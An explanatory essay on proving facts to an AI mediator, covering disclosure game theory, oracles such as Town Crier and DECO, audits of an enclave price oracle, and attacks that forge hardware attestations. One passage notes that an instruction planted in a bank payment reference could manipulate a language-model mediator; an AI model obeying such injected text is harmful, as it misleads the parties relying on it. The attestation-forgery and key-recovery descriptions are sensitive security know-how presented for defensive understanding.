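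A simple game shows why hiding the message matters. Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The sender sees the ball and wants the receiver to guess red. The receiver wants to guess correctly.

If the sender can only talk, it will say "red" whatever the ball's color, so the receiver ignores it and guesses blue. A mediator cannot help, because the sender would submit whichever message led to more guesses of red, regardless of the color. If the sender can prove the color directly to the receiver, the argument about silence applies, and the receiver guesses red only when the ball is red, which happens one time in three.

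With both proof and a mediator, the sender can do better. The mediator recommends red whenever it receives proof that the ball is red, and half the time when the ball is blue. In six typical draws, it recommends red for both red balls and for two of the four blue ones. A recommendation of red is right half the time, so the receiver is just willing to follow it. The sender therefore gets a guess of red two times in three.

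This is as much as the sender could get if it could bind itself in advance to any rule for revealing the color, a benchmark that economists call Bayesian persuasion. To say when a mediator can always match this benchmark, Whitmeyer and Zhang write *q*(*a* | θ) for the probability that the receiver takes action *a* when the sender's type is θ. An outcome *q* is obedient, meaning that the receiver is always willing to follow the recommendation, if

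Σ *p*(θ) *q*(*a* | θ) [*u*(*a*, θ) − *u*(*b*, θ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of actions *a* and *b*, where *p* is the receiver's initial belief, *u* is the receiver's payoff and the sum runs over θ.

The main theorem covers senders who want the same thing whatever their type, like a seller who always wants a higher price. For such senders, a mediator can bring about every obedient outcome, for every possible receiver, exactly when each type has a message that only it can send, a property called complete provability.

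One half of the proof constructs a plan in which each type submits its exclusive message and the mediator recommends an action with the probabilities that *q* gives for that type. After any other message, the mediator recommends whichever of the actions used in *q* the sender likes least. No type can submit another's exclusive message, so no type can gain by departing from the plan. The receiver follows the recommendations because *q* is obedient.

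For the other half, suppose some type has no exclusive message. Whitmeyer and Zhang construct a receiver who gains slightly from the sender's favorite action when facing this type and loses much more from it when facing any other. The receiver would take that action only if it were taken mainly for this type. But some other type can send whatever this type sends, and so can get the action just as often. The receiver therefore expects to lose from the action and refuses to take it. A mediator that could observe the type directly would avoid this problem.

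A mediator needs complete provability to be ready for any receiver, but a particular outcome may require much less. When the sender's preferences don't depend on its type, the designer can list the types whose payoff would be at least some given level, and check that each can prove it belongs on the list. If each can do so at every level, and the messages also distinguish the types within each list, the mediator can achieve the outcome. In the urn game, the sender with a red ball does best, so only that sender needs a proof.

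An enclave can act as this mediator. It can read the certificate, draw a recommendation using a rule that the receiver has checked through attestation, and release nothing else. But the choice of rule matters a good deal to the receiver. Under the rule in the urn game, the receiver guesses correctly four times in six, as often as if it always guessed blue. With direct proof, it would be right every time. The sender gets the whole benefit of the evidence under this rule, so a buyer offered such a program has good reason to ask for one that reveals more.

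### When types want different things

If senders of different types rank the actions differently, even complete provability doesn't make every obedient outcome achievable. Suppose one seller prefers to license its model, another prefers to sell it outright, and the buyer doesn't mind which. An obedient outcome could give each seller the arrangement it likes less. But either seller can withhold its proof, and the mediator must still recommend an arrangement when it receives none. Whichever arrangement it might recommend then, the seller who prefers that arrangement gains by withholding its proof.

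Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the mediator can bring about every obedient outcome only if provability is complete and no two types rank any pair of actions in strictly opposite ways. One of the actions in use is then always worst, or tied for worst, for every type, and the mediator can recommend it whenever someone withholds proof. When the ranking condition fails, a mediator can still sometimes help, but with only two actions and two types who want opposite things, it can never improve on the sender's best result from direct disclosure.

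A party with proof can also bypass the mediator, which the senders in this model cannot do. Koessler and Skreta (2019), in *Selling with evidence*, give an example in which a seller's product is equally likely to be of high or low quality and costs nothing to supply. There are two equally common kinds of buyer:

| Quality | Value to first kind of buyer | Value to second kind of buyer |
|---|---|---|
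| High | 5 | 3 |
| Low | 1 | 2 |

A seller who posts a price after the buyer has learned the quality earns 3 for high quality and 1 for low, or 2 on average. The seller can earn 2.5 on average by getting the buyer to agree, before seeing any proof, to pay 3 if the seller proves high quality and 2 otherwise. Both kinds of buyer accept, because they expect to pay 2.5 for something worth an average of 3 to one kind and 2.5 to the other.

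Without hard evidence, a seller could also average 2.5, but only by earning the same amount whatever the quality. Once quality is provable, that arrangement fails because a seller with a high-quality product can show the proof and charge 3. Evidence therefore makes lying harder, but it also makes refusing mediation more attractive. An enclave can keep a certificate secret, but it can't stop the seller from showing it directly to the buyer. Some outcomes that Whitmeyer and Zhang's mediator could achieve would fail for this reason.

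### The urn game in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) had 384 New York University undergraduates play the urn game for money. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could send a red, blue or empty message. In half the treatments, the software blocked false colors, so the sender could hide the truth but not misstate it. In the other half, the sender could send any of the three messages.

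The sender first announced a plan for how often it would send each message for each color. It then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The computer used the announced plan with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the treatment. Each person took part in only one of the six treatments and played 25 rounds with changing partners. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, after players had time to learn.

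Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information the senders gave away by calculating the correlation between the color of the ball and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. A value of 1 means the messages revealed everything, and 0 means they revealed nothing useful.

| Chance that the announced plan is used | False colors blocked: predicted | False colors blocked: observed | Any message allowed: predicted | Any message allowed: observed |
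|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

When senders were mostly free to change their plans, they revealed nearly everything if their messages were provable and nothing if they were not, which was close to the theory. As plans became more binding, senders hid more when they could not lie and revealed more when they could, as the theory also predicted.

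In the last row, senders revealed more than twice as much when the software blocked false messages, even though blocking should make no difference if the sender is fully bound by its plan. The actual receivers' guesses show a similar gap (a correlation of 0.68 with blocking and 0.22 without). Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to senders who acted as if their plans did not bind them. These senders promised to say "red" too often when they could lie and proved too much when they could not.

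In the 100 percent treatments, the computer applied the plan to the real color of the ball. An enclave running attested code can do the same only if it can determine the color. If it has to rely on the sender's word, the result is the same as in the case where talk reveals nothing.

The players were students playing for small sums, and AI agents might bargain more shrewdly or more naively. Other work that Fréchette and colleagues cite suggests that unraveling is unreliable among people. In earlier experiments, receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who kept quiet, so senders benefited from withholding information. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards also found that sellers did not disclose everything.

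### Proof that exposes a weak point

A party may refuse to prove a favorable fact because the proof would reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton use the example of two countries disputing a territory worth 1 to the winner. The first country offers a split, and the second can accept it or fight. The second country's army is either weak or strong, and only that country knows which. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't guess.

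For example, suppose a weak army wins with probability 0.3, a strong one wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If the first country thinks the chance of a strong army is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country would accept. A strong country expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, so it refuses and they go to war.

The strong country could invite inspectors to see its army. The first country would then offer 0.6, but the inspectors would also see the weak point. An attack on that point would leave the strong country worse off than war without the inspection, so it refuses the inspection and unraveling never starts. A company may face the same choice if it can prove that its AI model is good only by handing over all the model's parameters.

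DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. The strong country lets the inspectors in only if the first country has bound itself to offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and not to attack the weak point. The strong country then gets 0.7 and the first country gets 0.3, instead of the 0.6 and 0.2 they would expect from war.

The general version uses programs that can read each other, as Forges's model does. If everyone has submitted the agreed program, they all disclose their types to each other and carry out the agreed outcome. If one party has submitted something different, the others share their types only among themselves and punish that party. They withhold their types from it because a party that knew them might be able to escape the worst of the punishment.

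DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the parties can reach any feasible payoffs this way, provided each party expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punish it without telling it their types. Forges's earlier version of this folk theorem also required the payoffs to be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would rather be treated as another. The split in the example fails that requirement, because a weak country would rather have the 0.7 meant for a strong one than the 0.3 meant for itself. The requirement is unnecessary when a party cannot pass for another type. To get the 0.7, the weak country would have to disclose a strong army, which it doesn't have.

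The theorem shows which agreements are possible, and there are usually many. It doesn't predict which one the parties will choose, and they may still quarrel over how to divide the gains.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are also brittle, since two companies are unlikely to write identical code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore build a program that runs the other programs to see what they would do. Each program has a small probability ε of disclosing and cooperating without checking, which keeps the programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that for two players this is close to an earlier program by Caspar Oesterheld for games without private information. A cheater can exploit the unchecked cooperation, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent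 of it when ε is 0.01.

Sharing a program can leak the secrets it contains. As one remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the programs decide. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The box works much like an enclave. DiGiovanni and Clifton note, however, that present AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to bind themselves that their theorem requires.

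An enclave may also offer a simpler way to prevent the war, by letting the second country prove its strength without revealing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that ordinary disclosure would be enough in that case. A program in the enclave could examine the full inspection report and release only the word "strong" or "weak". The first country would then know enough to make a fair offer without learning anything that helps it attack.

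All these results assume that proof exists, and none provides a way to produce it. Whitmeyer and Zhang take the sets *M*(θ) as given, and DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a disclosed type is the true one. Koessler and Skreta defend the assumption by pointing out that certificates such as hygiene grades and credit ratings often come from outside the deal. In the border dispute, the evidence came from inspectors who had seen the army. If the second country had written the report itself, a weak country could have written the same one. In the notation above, *E*ₘ would then contain both types, and the report would be no more credible than an unsupported claim, however securely the enclave handled it. A certificate is hard evidence only if parties for whom it would be false cannot get it. In practice, false certificates are usually difficult but not impossible to get.

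## Can the enclave fetch the facts itself?

When a claim concerns something that a bank or tax office has recorded, the mediator could often read the record on a website instead of taking the party's word. A program can get outside data, with proof of where it came from, through a system called an oracle. That proof doesn't show that the data is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an oracle that can show a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it really rained.

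### Why a secure connection leaves no proof

Suppose a buyer logs in to its bank and sees a balance of $1,840. The connection uses TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The bank's server first proves its identity with a certificate and a digital signature, and the two computers agree on shared secret keys. Every later message carries a tag computed from the message and a shared key. If the tag is right, the buyer can be sure the bank sent the message, because nobody else has the key.

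The seller cannot draw the same conclusion from a recording of the session. The buyer also has the key, so it could have written "balance: $900,000" and computed a valid tag for it. A screenshot is even easier to fake. *PDFS* (Guarnizo and Szalachowski, 2018) explains that TLS protects the two ends of a conversation but gives neither a way to prove to an outsider what the other one sent.

Websites could solve this by signing their data. In Guarnizo and Szalachowski's own system, a publisher keeps its records in a log that it can extend but not rewrite, and posts a short fingerprint of the log on a blockchain. Anyone can then check that a record came from that publisher. But this works only for publishers that join, and few banks have a reason to. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) also point out in *DECO* that a website that signs data decides which data its users can take elsewhere. Two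 other approaches work without changes to websites.

### Letting the enclave log in

Town Crier, a system from 2016, puts the browser inside the enclave. It works roughly as follows:

1. The user checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts a request to it, including a password if the site needs one.
2. The enclave opens a TLS session with the website and checks the site's certificate. The host machine passes the packets along but cannot read or change them.
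3. The program picks out the fact it needs from the reply.
4. It signs that fact with a key that never leaves the enclave.

The user never holds the session key, so they cannot forge the reply. If the mediator fetches the fact itself, the last step is unnecessary, because its program can use the fact directly and the other party has already checked the program's code.

This adds little work to an ordinary web visit, but it relies entirely on the chip. According to Town Crier's website, users "need only believe that SGX is properly implemented". Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, call Town Crier the first oracle of its kind and add that researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. A break is serious because the enclave holds the user's password as well as the answer. Town Crier itself appears dormant. Its public code was last changed in November 2021,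 according to *Town Crier*, an index page on Ecosyste.ms. Newer oracles use the same design, and two teams of auditors have published the faults they found in one of them.

### Splitting the key

DECO needs no special hardware. It splits the key between the user and a second party, the verifier, so the user doesn't have the whole key until it is too late to forge anything. To the website, the two look like one ordinary visitor.

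The trick depends on how TLS creates its keys. Both ends start from a public point *G* on an elliptic curve. Multiplying *G* by a secret number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. The server picks a secret *s* and sends *S* = *sG*. In an ordinary session the user would pick one secret in return. In DECO the user picks *p*, the verifier picks *v*, and the user sends the server the sum *pG* + *vG*. The server then computes the shared secret

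*Z* = *s*(*pG* + *vG*) = *pS* + *vS*

The user can compute *pS* and the verifier can compute *vS*, but neither knows the total, *Z*. They run a joint calculation that turns these two shares into session keys without revealing *Z* to either of them. In the version of TLS that Zhang and colleagues use to explain the protocol, the user receives the key that encrypts messages, and the key that makes the tags stays split between the user and the verifier.

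The rest takes four steps:

1. The user and the verifier jointly compute the tag for the user's request. The verifier does not see the request or the password in it.
2. The website replies, and the user sends the verifier the reply in encrypted form. This commits the user to one text, which it could not have forged because it lacked half of the tag key.
3. The verifier hands over its half, and the user checks that the reply is genuine.
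4. The user gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the reply is true and reveals nothing else about it.

Zhang and colleagues timed DECO with TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol, over a long-distance connection. The opening handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request 2.52 seconds. Proofs for three test applications took between 3 and 13 seconds, so a complete check took roughly 8 to 18 seconds. That delay is long for a price feed but hardly matters in a negotiation between two companies. DECO saves much of its time by proving less. A direct proof that one encrypted record contains what the user claims would have to reproduce 1,024 runs of the AES cipher, while DECO needs only 3.

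The verifier only needs to be trusted to keep its half of the key secret until the user has committed. If it leaks that half early, the user can forge the reply. It cannot leak the user's password or account details, because it never sees them. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using several independent verifiers and accepting the majority's answer.

Juels and Koushanfar report that people now often call these methods zkTLS, and they consider both zkTLS and the enclave approach practical today. Either approach can export data without the website's consent or knowledge, which raises legal questions that Zhang and colleagues discuss but do not settle.

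### Is there more than $1,000 in the account?

Take the buyer with $1,840 in the bank, and suppose the seller will negotiate only with someone who has more than $1,000. The mediator needs one bit of information:

*b* = 1 if balance > 1,000, and 0 otherwise

With Town Crier, the buyer sends its bank password to the enclave. The enclave logs in, reads the balance of 1,840, compares it with 1,000, keeps the "yes" and deletes everything else. With DECO, the buyer logs in from its own computer while the mediator acts as verifier. The buyer then proves that the balance field in the bank's reply contains a number above 1,000. The mediator receives the "yes" but not 1,840 or the password.

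This message is hard evidence in the sense used earlier, because only buyers with more than $1,000 can send it. A "no" may not arrive, because in DECO the buyer reads the reply before proving anything, so a buyer with $300 can break off and blame the network. The mediator has to decide in advance how to treat a missing answer, and "no" is usually the safe choice.

A buyer with $300 could also try to cheat with genuine data. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who includes the text "balance: $5000" in a message to the bank's help desk, then opens the list of pending messages in the same session. The bank's server then sends that text over the secure connection. If the proof shows only that the text appears somewhere in the reply, the customer passes. DECO prevents this by making the customer also prove where the text appears in the page's structure. For example, the bank's software may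 put a special character before its own fields and never allow that character in customers' text. A program that reads the page inside an enclave must also check where the text appears.

Each answer reveals little, but a seller who could choose a new threshold after every reply could narrow the balance to about a thousandth of the original range in ten questions. The agreed program should therefore fix the threshold, or at least limit the number of questions.

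DECO works without an enclave, but using one as the verifier keeps the answer inside it until the program determines what to release. A leak from the enclave would then expose a "yes" rather than the buyer's bank password. The seller could act as verifier instead and would not have to trust any hardware, but would learn the answer, which the best mediators described earlier often need to keep hidden.

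### Giving authenticated data to a model

A lender or an AI mediator may want a judgment on a whole set of documents, which is hard to express as a single comparison. Juels and Koushanfar propose props (short for "protected pipelines"), which carry authenticated private data into a machine-learning model and prove what the model did with it.

In their example, Bob asks a company called PrivaLoan for a loan. He collects financial documents *X* from his bank, runs PrivaLoan's model *M* on them, and sends only the decision *Y* with a proof that *X* came from an approved bank and that *Y* = *M*(*X*). Either kind of oracle can supply the first part of the proof.

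The second part needs a "pinned" model, which means PrivaLoan must know which model ran, its settings, such as the random seed, and any processing before or after it, since a change in any of these can change the decision. Running the model in an enclave pins it, because the attestation can cover all of these. Juels and Koushanfar think this is practical now that Nvidia's graphics processors support enclaves. In 2024 they considered purely cryptographic proofs usable only for small models. PrivaLoan could also accept a looser pin, such as proof that the documents went to a named AI service, but operators of these services often change their models without notice.

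Bob can also apply a filter *f*, for example to remove his address, and send *f*(*X*). The proof then identifies the filter, so PrivaLoan can refuse a filter that removes too much.

Juels and Koushanfar add that limiting an applicant to genuine bank records makes the model much harder to fool, because the applicant can't freely edit a document until the model gives the wrong answer. Some manipulation is still possible, though, because bank records contain text that customers wrote. A friend could send Bob one cent with an instruction to the model in the payment reference, and the bank would include that text in an authentic statement. A mediator built on a language model would be safer if it received only the fields it needs.

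### What auditors found in an enclave oracle

Two security firms independently examined the same version of Aleo Oracle in August 2025. Its program runs in an Intel SGX enclave, fetches prices from cryptocurrency exchanges, averages them and signs the result for use on the Aleo blockchain. *Auditing Report for Aleo Oracle* (Susil and Stephens, 2025) lists 52 issues, five of high or critical severity. The developers had fixed 37 by the time the report appeared. Many of the issues would have let a correctly attested program sign a wrong fact, though neither audit describes anyone exploiting them.

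One fault was that the program stopped reading long web pages at a size limit without giving a warning. Cutting off a page in the JSON data format usually caused an error, but cut-off HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, often still parsed. If the value the user wanted lay near the limit, the enclave could attest to an incomplete one.

Another fault affected the average. The program weighted each price by trading volume, using

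average price = Σ (price × volume) / Σ volume

but did not check whether the same exchange appeared twice. Suppose one exchange reports a price of 100 and another 130, each with a volume of 10. The average is 115. If the second exchange's entry appears twice, the average rises to 120, and the program still counts two exchanges, which was the minimum it required.

It also had no defense against a single absurd price. Susil and Stephens compare this with a 2019 incident at Synthetix, a cryptocurrency project. One data source gave a price for the Korean won that was 1,000 times too high. Only two sources were working, so the oracle averaged their prices and passed on the result.

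The fault that Susil and Stephens rated critical let an outsider choose the oracle's sources. Exchanges block computers that send too many requests, and anyone could make the oracle send requests to any exchange. An attacker could get the oracle banned from the honest exchanges and leave it with only two exchanges, one of which the attacker could influence. The developers then allowed only one approved client to contact the oracle, and promised proper limits later.

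Other faults concerned the connection. The enclave accepted certificates from about 145 certificate authorities, according to zkSecurity's *Audit of Venture23 Aleo Oracle* (2025). The host controls how the enclave looks up web addresses, so it could send the enclave to a false exchange if it obtained a certificate from any one of those authorities. The developers now restrict which authorities the program accepts. Users could also add hidden instructions to a request. The program sent these to the website but replaced them with asterisks in the signed record, so a reader could not tell what request the website had received. The developers fixed this as well.

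The program also followed redirects, so a user could name an approved site that forwards visitors elsewhere, and the enclave would fetch data from the unapproved destination. The developers responded by dropping general web requests and supporting only price feeds. That makes sense for a price oracle, but a mediator that has to check bank balances in one case and company filings in another needs general web requests.

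zkSecurity also showed that the machine's owner could set its clock to December 2030 and have the enclave sign that date. The blockchain program accepts only prices with a later date than the last one, so a single such price could have blocked all updates for years. The oracle now gets the time from a signed outside source.

The two firms disagreed about the severity of one problem. Aleo's blockchain cannot check Intel's attestations, so it accepts any price signed with a key on an approved list. The attestation did not cover that signing key. Susil and Stephens rated this as high severity because someone could pair a genuine attestation with a key made outside any enclave and persuade the list's managers to approve it. zkSecurity rated it low because the attacker would still need an approved key. The severity depends on how carefully the managers check keys before approving them. An easy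 fix is for the enclave to include a hash of its signing key in the attestation, but the developers postponed this to a later release.

Both audits warn that if an approved key leaked, whoever held it could sign and submit an invented price, and the blockchain would treat it as data from the enclave.

### Forged attestations

The keys that sign attestations pose the same danger. A party that steals one can create a signing key on an ordinary computer and forge an attestation that this key belongs to the agreed program in a genuine enclave. The program's measurement is public, so the party can copy it. It then signs "the bank reported $900,000" with the new key. The other side's checks of the certificates, the measurement and the signature all pass, although nobody contacted the bank.

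Such a party could fake the whole mediator in the same way, and the other side would then encrypt its secrets to a program the forger controls.

*Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes TEE.fail, an attack that steals these keys from current Intel servers. It requires an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the data passing between them. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

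The data on the memory bus is encrypted, but Intel's server chips encrypt it deterministically. The same content at the same address always looks the same. Signing an attestation uses a fresh secret number *k*, which the software processes a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it reads an entry from a table in memory. By recognizing the encrypted entries, the attacker learns which ones the software read, and so learns *k*. A signature of this type consists of two public numbers *r* and *s* that satisfy

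*s* = (*h* + *rd*) / *k*

where *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a known prime. Once *k* is known, *d* = (*sk* − *h*) / *r*. One signature is enough.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its attestation keys, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully up to date. They could then sign any report they liked for either of Intel's enclave technologies, SGX and TDX. They also passed off an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed Intel's signature checks at the highest trust level. WireTap,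 a related attack on older memory, had appeared a month earlier, in September 2025. Its discoverers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and receive the secret from which the network derives its keys.

An attacker doesn't need access to the machine that runs the mediator. Attestation shows that a report came from a genuine chip but usually not whose chip it was, so a party can buy a server, open it at home and use its key. Producing a false proof for facts fetched by an Intel enclave now takes a server, about $1,000 of equipment and some skill. That may still deter fraud in small deals but won't in a deal worth millions.

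AMD's chips sign attestations in a separate security processor, and TEE.fail did not extract the attestation key. It did recover signing keys from software running inside an AMD enclave, which would be enough to forge the output of an oracle that keeps its key there. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack mentioned earlier, which uses software alone to forge attestations on Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key and derives the keys so that old firmware cannot compute the keys of newer versions. The attack loads outdated firmware, takes control of it and reads the root secret from which all the keys are derived. The attacker can then claim to run any version, including the one that fixes the flaw. Asad and colleagues note that AMD has patched the initial entry point.

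A second software attack, Fabricked, interferes with how AMD chips route memory traffic during startup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (2026), it lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and it succeeded every time.

The chip makers have mostly responded to the physical attacks by saying that their products were never meant to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Intel takes the same view. It told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how its current chips encrypt memory, but it can revoke individual keys. In November 2025, Intel announced that it had updated its revocation lists so that reports from an automated forging tool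 built by the TEE.fail researchers would fail verification. But a verifier with an old copy of the list will still accept them. Intel also has to find out that a key was stolen before it can revoke it, and a party that forges one report for one valuable deal has no reason to reveal the theft.

### Showing where the machine is

Since the chips cannot protect against attacks by their owners, most remedies are meant to keep both parties from physically accessing the machine. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party host the enclave, and suggests cloud companies, whose data centers are guarded and often at undisclosed locations.

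The other side still needs proof that the enclave is in the cloud company's data center, and an ordinary attestation may not provide it. The engineer at Ritual compared the three largest cloud companies. For standard Intel and AMD enclaves, Google did not sign any statement that a machine was in its data centers, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and get an attestation that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Microsoft's attestations show that a machine belongs to its cloud, but outsiders cannot confirm that the layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's program matches its published source code. For Nitro enclaves, a single signature from Amazon covers both the code and the location. But Nitro enclaves do not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's do, so they do not protect against an Amazon employee with access to the hardware.

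Intel has designed a general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator of a data center signs the identifier of each processor it controls, and a verifier accepts only attestations from those processors. Resetting a processor gives it a new identifier, so verifiers stop accepting reports forged under the old one. Intel had not yet released the tools when the Ritual engineer's post appeared. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a similar protocol that requires signatures traceable to both the chip maker and the data center. *TEE Anchor* (2026) lets any trusted organization vouch for its own machines. It assumes an attacker who can extract keys from a server they own but cannot touch the organization's machines, so a report forged with those keys lacks the organization's endorsement. A simpler version is a list of approved processors, which Chuang and colleagues say several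 blockchain projects are already introducing.

All these schemes make the parties depend on the operator again, which many parties used an enclave to avoid. An operator could help one side cheat, and Fabricked shows that on some machines the operator could do this without opening the computer's case. The risk is much smaller if the operator has no stake in the deal and has a large business to lose.

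Several operators are harder to corrupt than one. Five enclaves at five companies could each log in to the buyer's bank, and the mediator could accept the balance only if most of them agree on it. But the buyer would have to give its password to all five, and a leak at any one would expose it. The Ritual engineer describes a general conflict in which adding operators makes results harder to falsify but secrets easier to steal. DECO largely avoids this conflict for facts that a website can supply. Five verifiers could each take part in a session with the bank without seeing the password or the balance, and a buyer with $300 would need help from three of them to pass as having more than $1,000.

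## When is an authentic record still misleading?

The seller in the earlier example wanted a buyer with more than $1,000 to spend. Even if the chip is sound, the operator is honest, and the mediator's program reads the right number on the bank's website, a buyer who doesn't have that much to spend can still pass the test.

The seller can draw the wrong conclusion even when the mediator receives exactly what the bank recorded. The bank may have credited a stranger's deposit to the buyer's account by mistake. A friend at the bank may have changed the balance. The buyer may have borrowed $800 that morning, planning to repay it that evening. Or the buyer may really have $1,840 in this account but owe $5,000 to another bank, and mention only the account.

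An authentic record can still mislead if the source is wrong or colludes with a party, or if a party shapes the record before anyone reads it or chooses which record to show. Better encryption and attestation don't prevent this, because the record already gets from the source to the enclave unaltered.

### Signed records

The mediator can accept a record signed by its keeper, such as a bank, instead of logging in to a website. The keeper computes a digital signature from the text and a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one digit of the text changes. The buyer cannot compute the bank's signature, so a signed statement convinces outsiders, unlike a recording of a TLS session. The buyer also doesn't have to give anyone a password.

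The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard format for such records, called the verifiable credential. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. An issuer, such as a university, signs statements about someone. A holder, such as a graduate, keeps the credential and presents it when needed. A verifier, such as an employer, checks it. In the buyer's case, the bank would be the issuer, the buyer the holder and the mediator's program the verifier.

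Verification checks a credential's format, its signature and, if the issuer publishes a list of withdrawn credentials, whether the credential is on it. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly that verification does not cover whether the credential's statements are true. It also leaves verifiers to decide which issuers to trust, and for what.

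The choice of which issuers to trust matters because anyone can be one. The standard even lets holders issue credentials about themselves. Sporny and colleagues give the example of a person who certifies that their favorite cheese is Gouda. The owner of a poor AI model could likewise certify that the model is good, or set up an impressively named institute to do so. Either credential would carry a valid signature. The two parties therefore have to agree, before the enclave starts, on a list of issuers and what each may vouch for. For example, they could accept a bank's statement of a customer's balance but not its assessment of the customer's software.

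Holders can also leave out parts of a credential. This protects privacy, since a customer can prove their age without giving an address, but it also lets a borrower show an income and hide the debts listed beside it. With an enclave, privacy is much less of a reason to leave anything out, because the mediator can require the whole credential without showing it to the other side.

The mediator cannot demand a credential that it does not know exists. The earlier argument that a seller's silence is revealing holds only when the mediator knows there is something to show. To find a buyer's debts, the mediator would do better to ask a credit bureau, which collects records from many lenders, than to ask a bank the buyer chose.

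A party can mislead the mediator by choosing which records to disclose, even if each record is reliable on its own. Suppose inspectors wrongly pass a faulty machine one time in ten, and their errors are independent. A seller who hires five of them to inspect a faulty machine has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one favorable report, and can disclose only that report. The mediator can prevent this by choosing the inspector itself, or by accepting only inspections registered before their results were known.

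### Who answers for a false record?

An issuer cannot easily deny a statement it has signed, which helps anyone seeking compensation if the statement turns out to be false. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) deals with one part of this, the liability of trust service providers, which are businesses that supply things like the certificates behind electronic signatures. As adopted, it makes them liable for damage they cause, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet their obligations under the regulation. If the provider lacks the EU's "qualified" status, the person claiming damages has to prove the intent or negligence.

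A provider that carelessly gave an impostor a certificate in a bank's name could owe damages under this rule. The rule would not obviously cover a bank that signs a wrong balance, so the seller would probably have to rely on contract or fraud law.

As with a data center operator, the threat of a lawsuit deters a record's issuer from colluding with a party only if the issuer has more to lose than the party can offer. That threat may not deter a consultant who depends on the seller for most of their income.

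An enclave can make fraud harder to prove in court. If the program deletes every input once the deal is done, as the parties usually want, a buyer who later discovers fraud has no signed record to use as evidence. The parties could have the enclave keep an encrypted copy that only an arbitrator can open, but the inputs it holds might later leak.

### Cameras and sensors

If the claim is that a warehouse is full, there may be no record to fetch. The closest substitute is a signed measurement from a device, and camera makers already sell devices that produce these. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a signature when the camera takes a picture. It follows C2PA, a standard for recording an image's origin and edits.

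The obvious way to fake a photograph with such a camera is to photograph a screen. Sony's cameras therefore record extra information that its service uses to determine whether the subject was three-dimensional. But Sony says the service does not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true". A seller could photograph someone else's full warehouse, or stack empty boxes in its own. The mediator could rule out old photographs by asking for a picture that includes a card showing a number it has just chosen, but the boxes in the new picture could still be empty.

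In 2025 a Nikon camera failed at the easier task of signing only what it had captured. On August 27, Nikon released firmware that added C2PA signing to its Z6III, a feature meant mainly for media organizations and creators whose work has to be trusted. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack obtained a signature for a picture the camera had not taken.

He took the picture with a second camera that had no signing feature and moved its memory card to the Z6III. He then used the multiple-exposure mode, which merges a stored image with a new shot, and left the lens cap on so the new shot was black. The Z6III signed the result, which also passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online verification tool, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

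Over the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. He converted the picture to Nikon's raw format, grafted it onto a file from the second camera and repeated the earlier trick. The camera's own software signed pixels that had not come through its lens, so he did not need to steal a key or break the cryptography.

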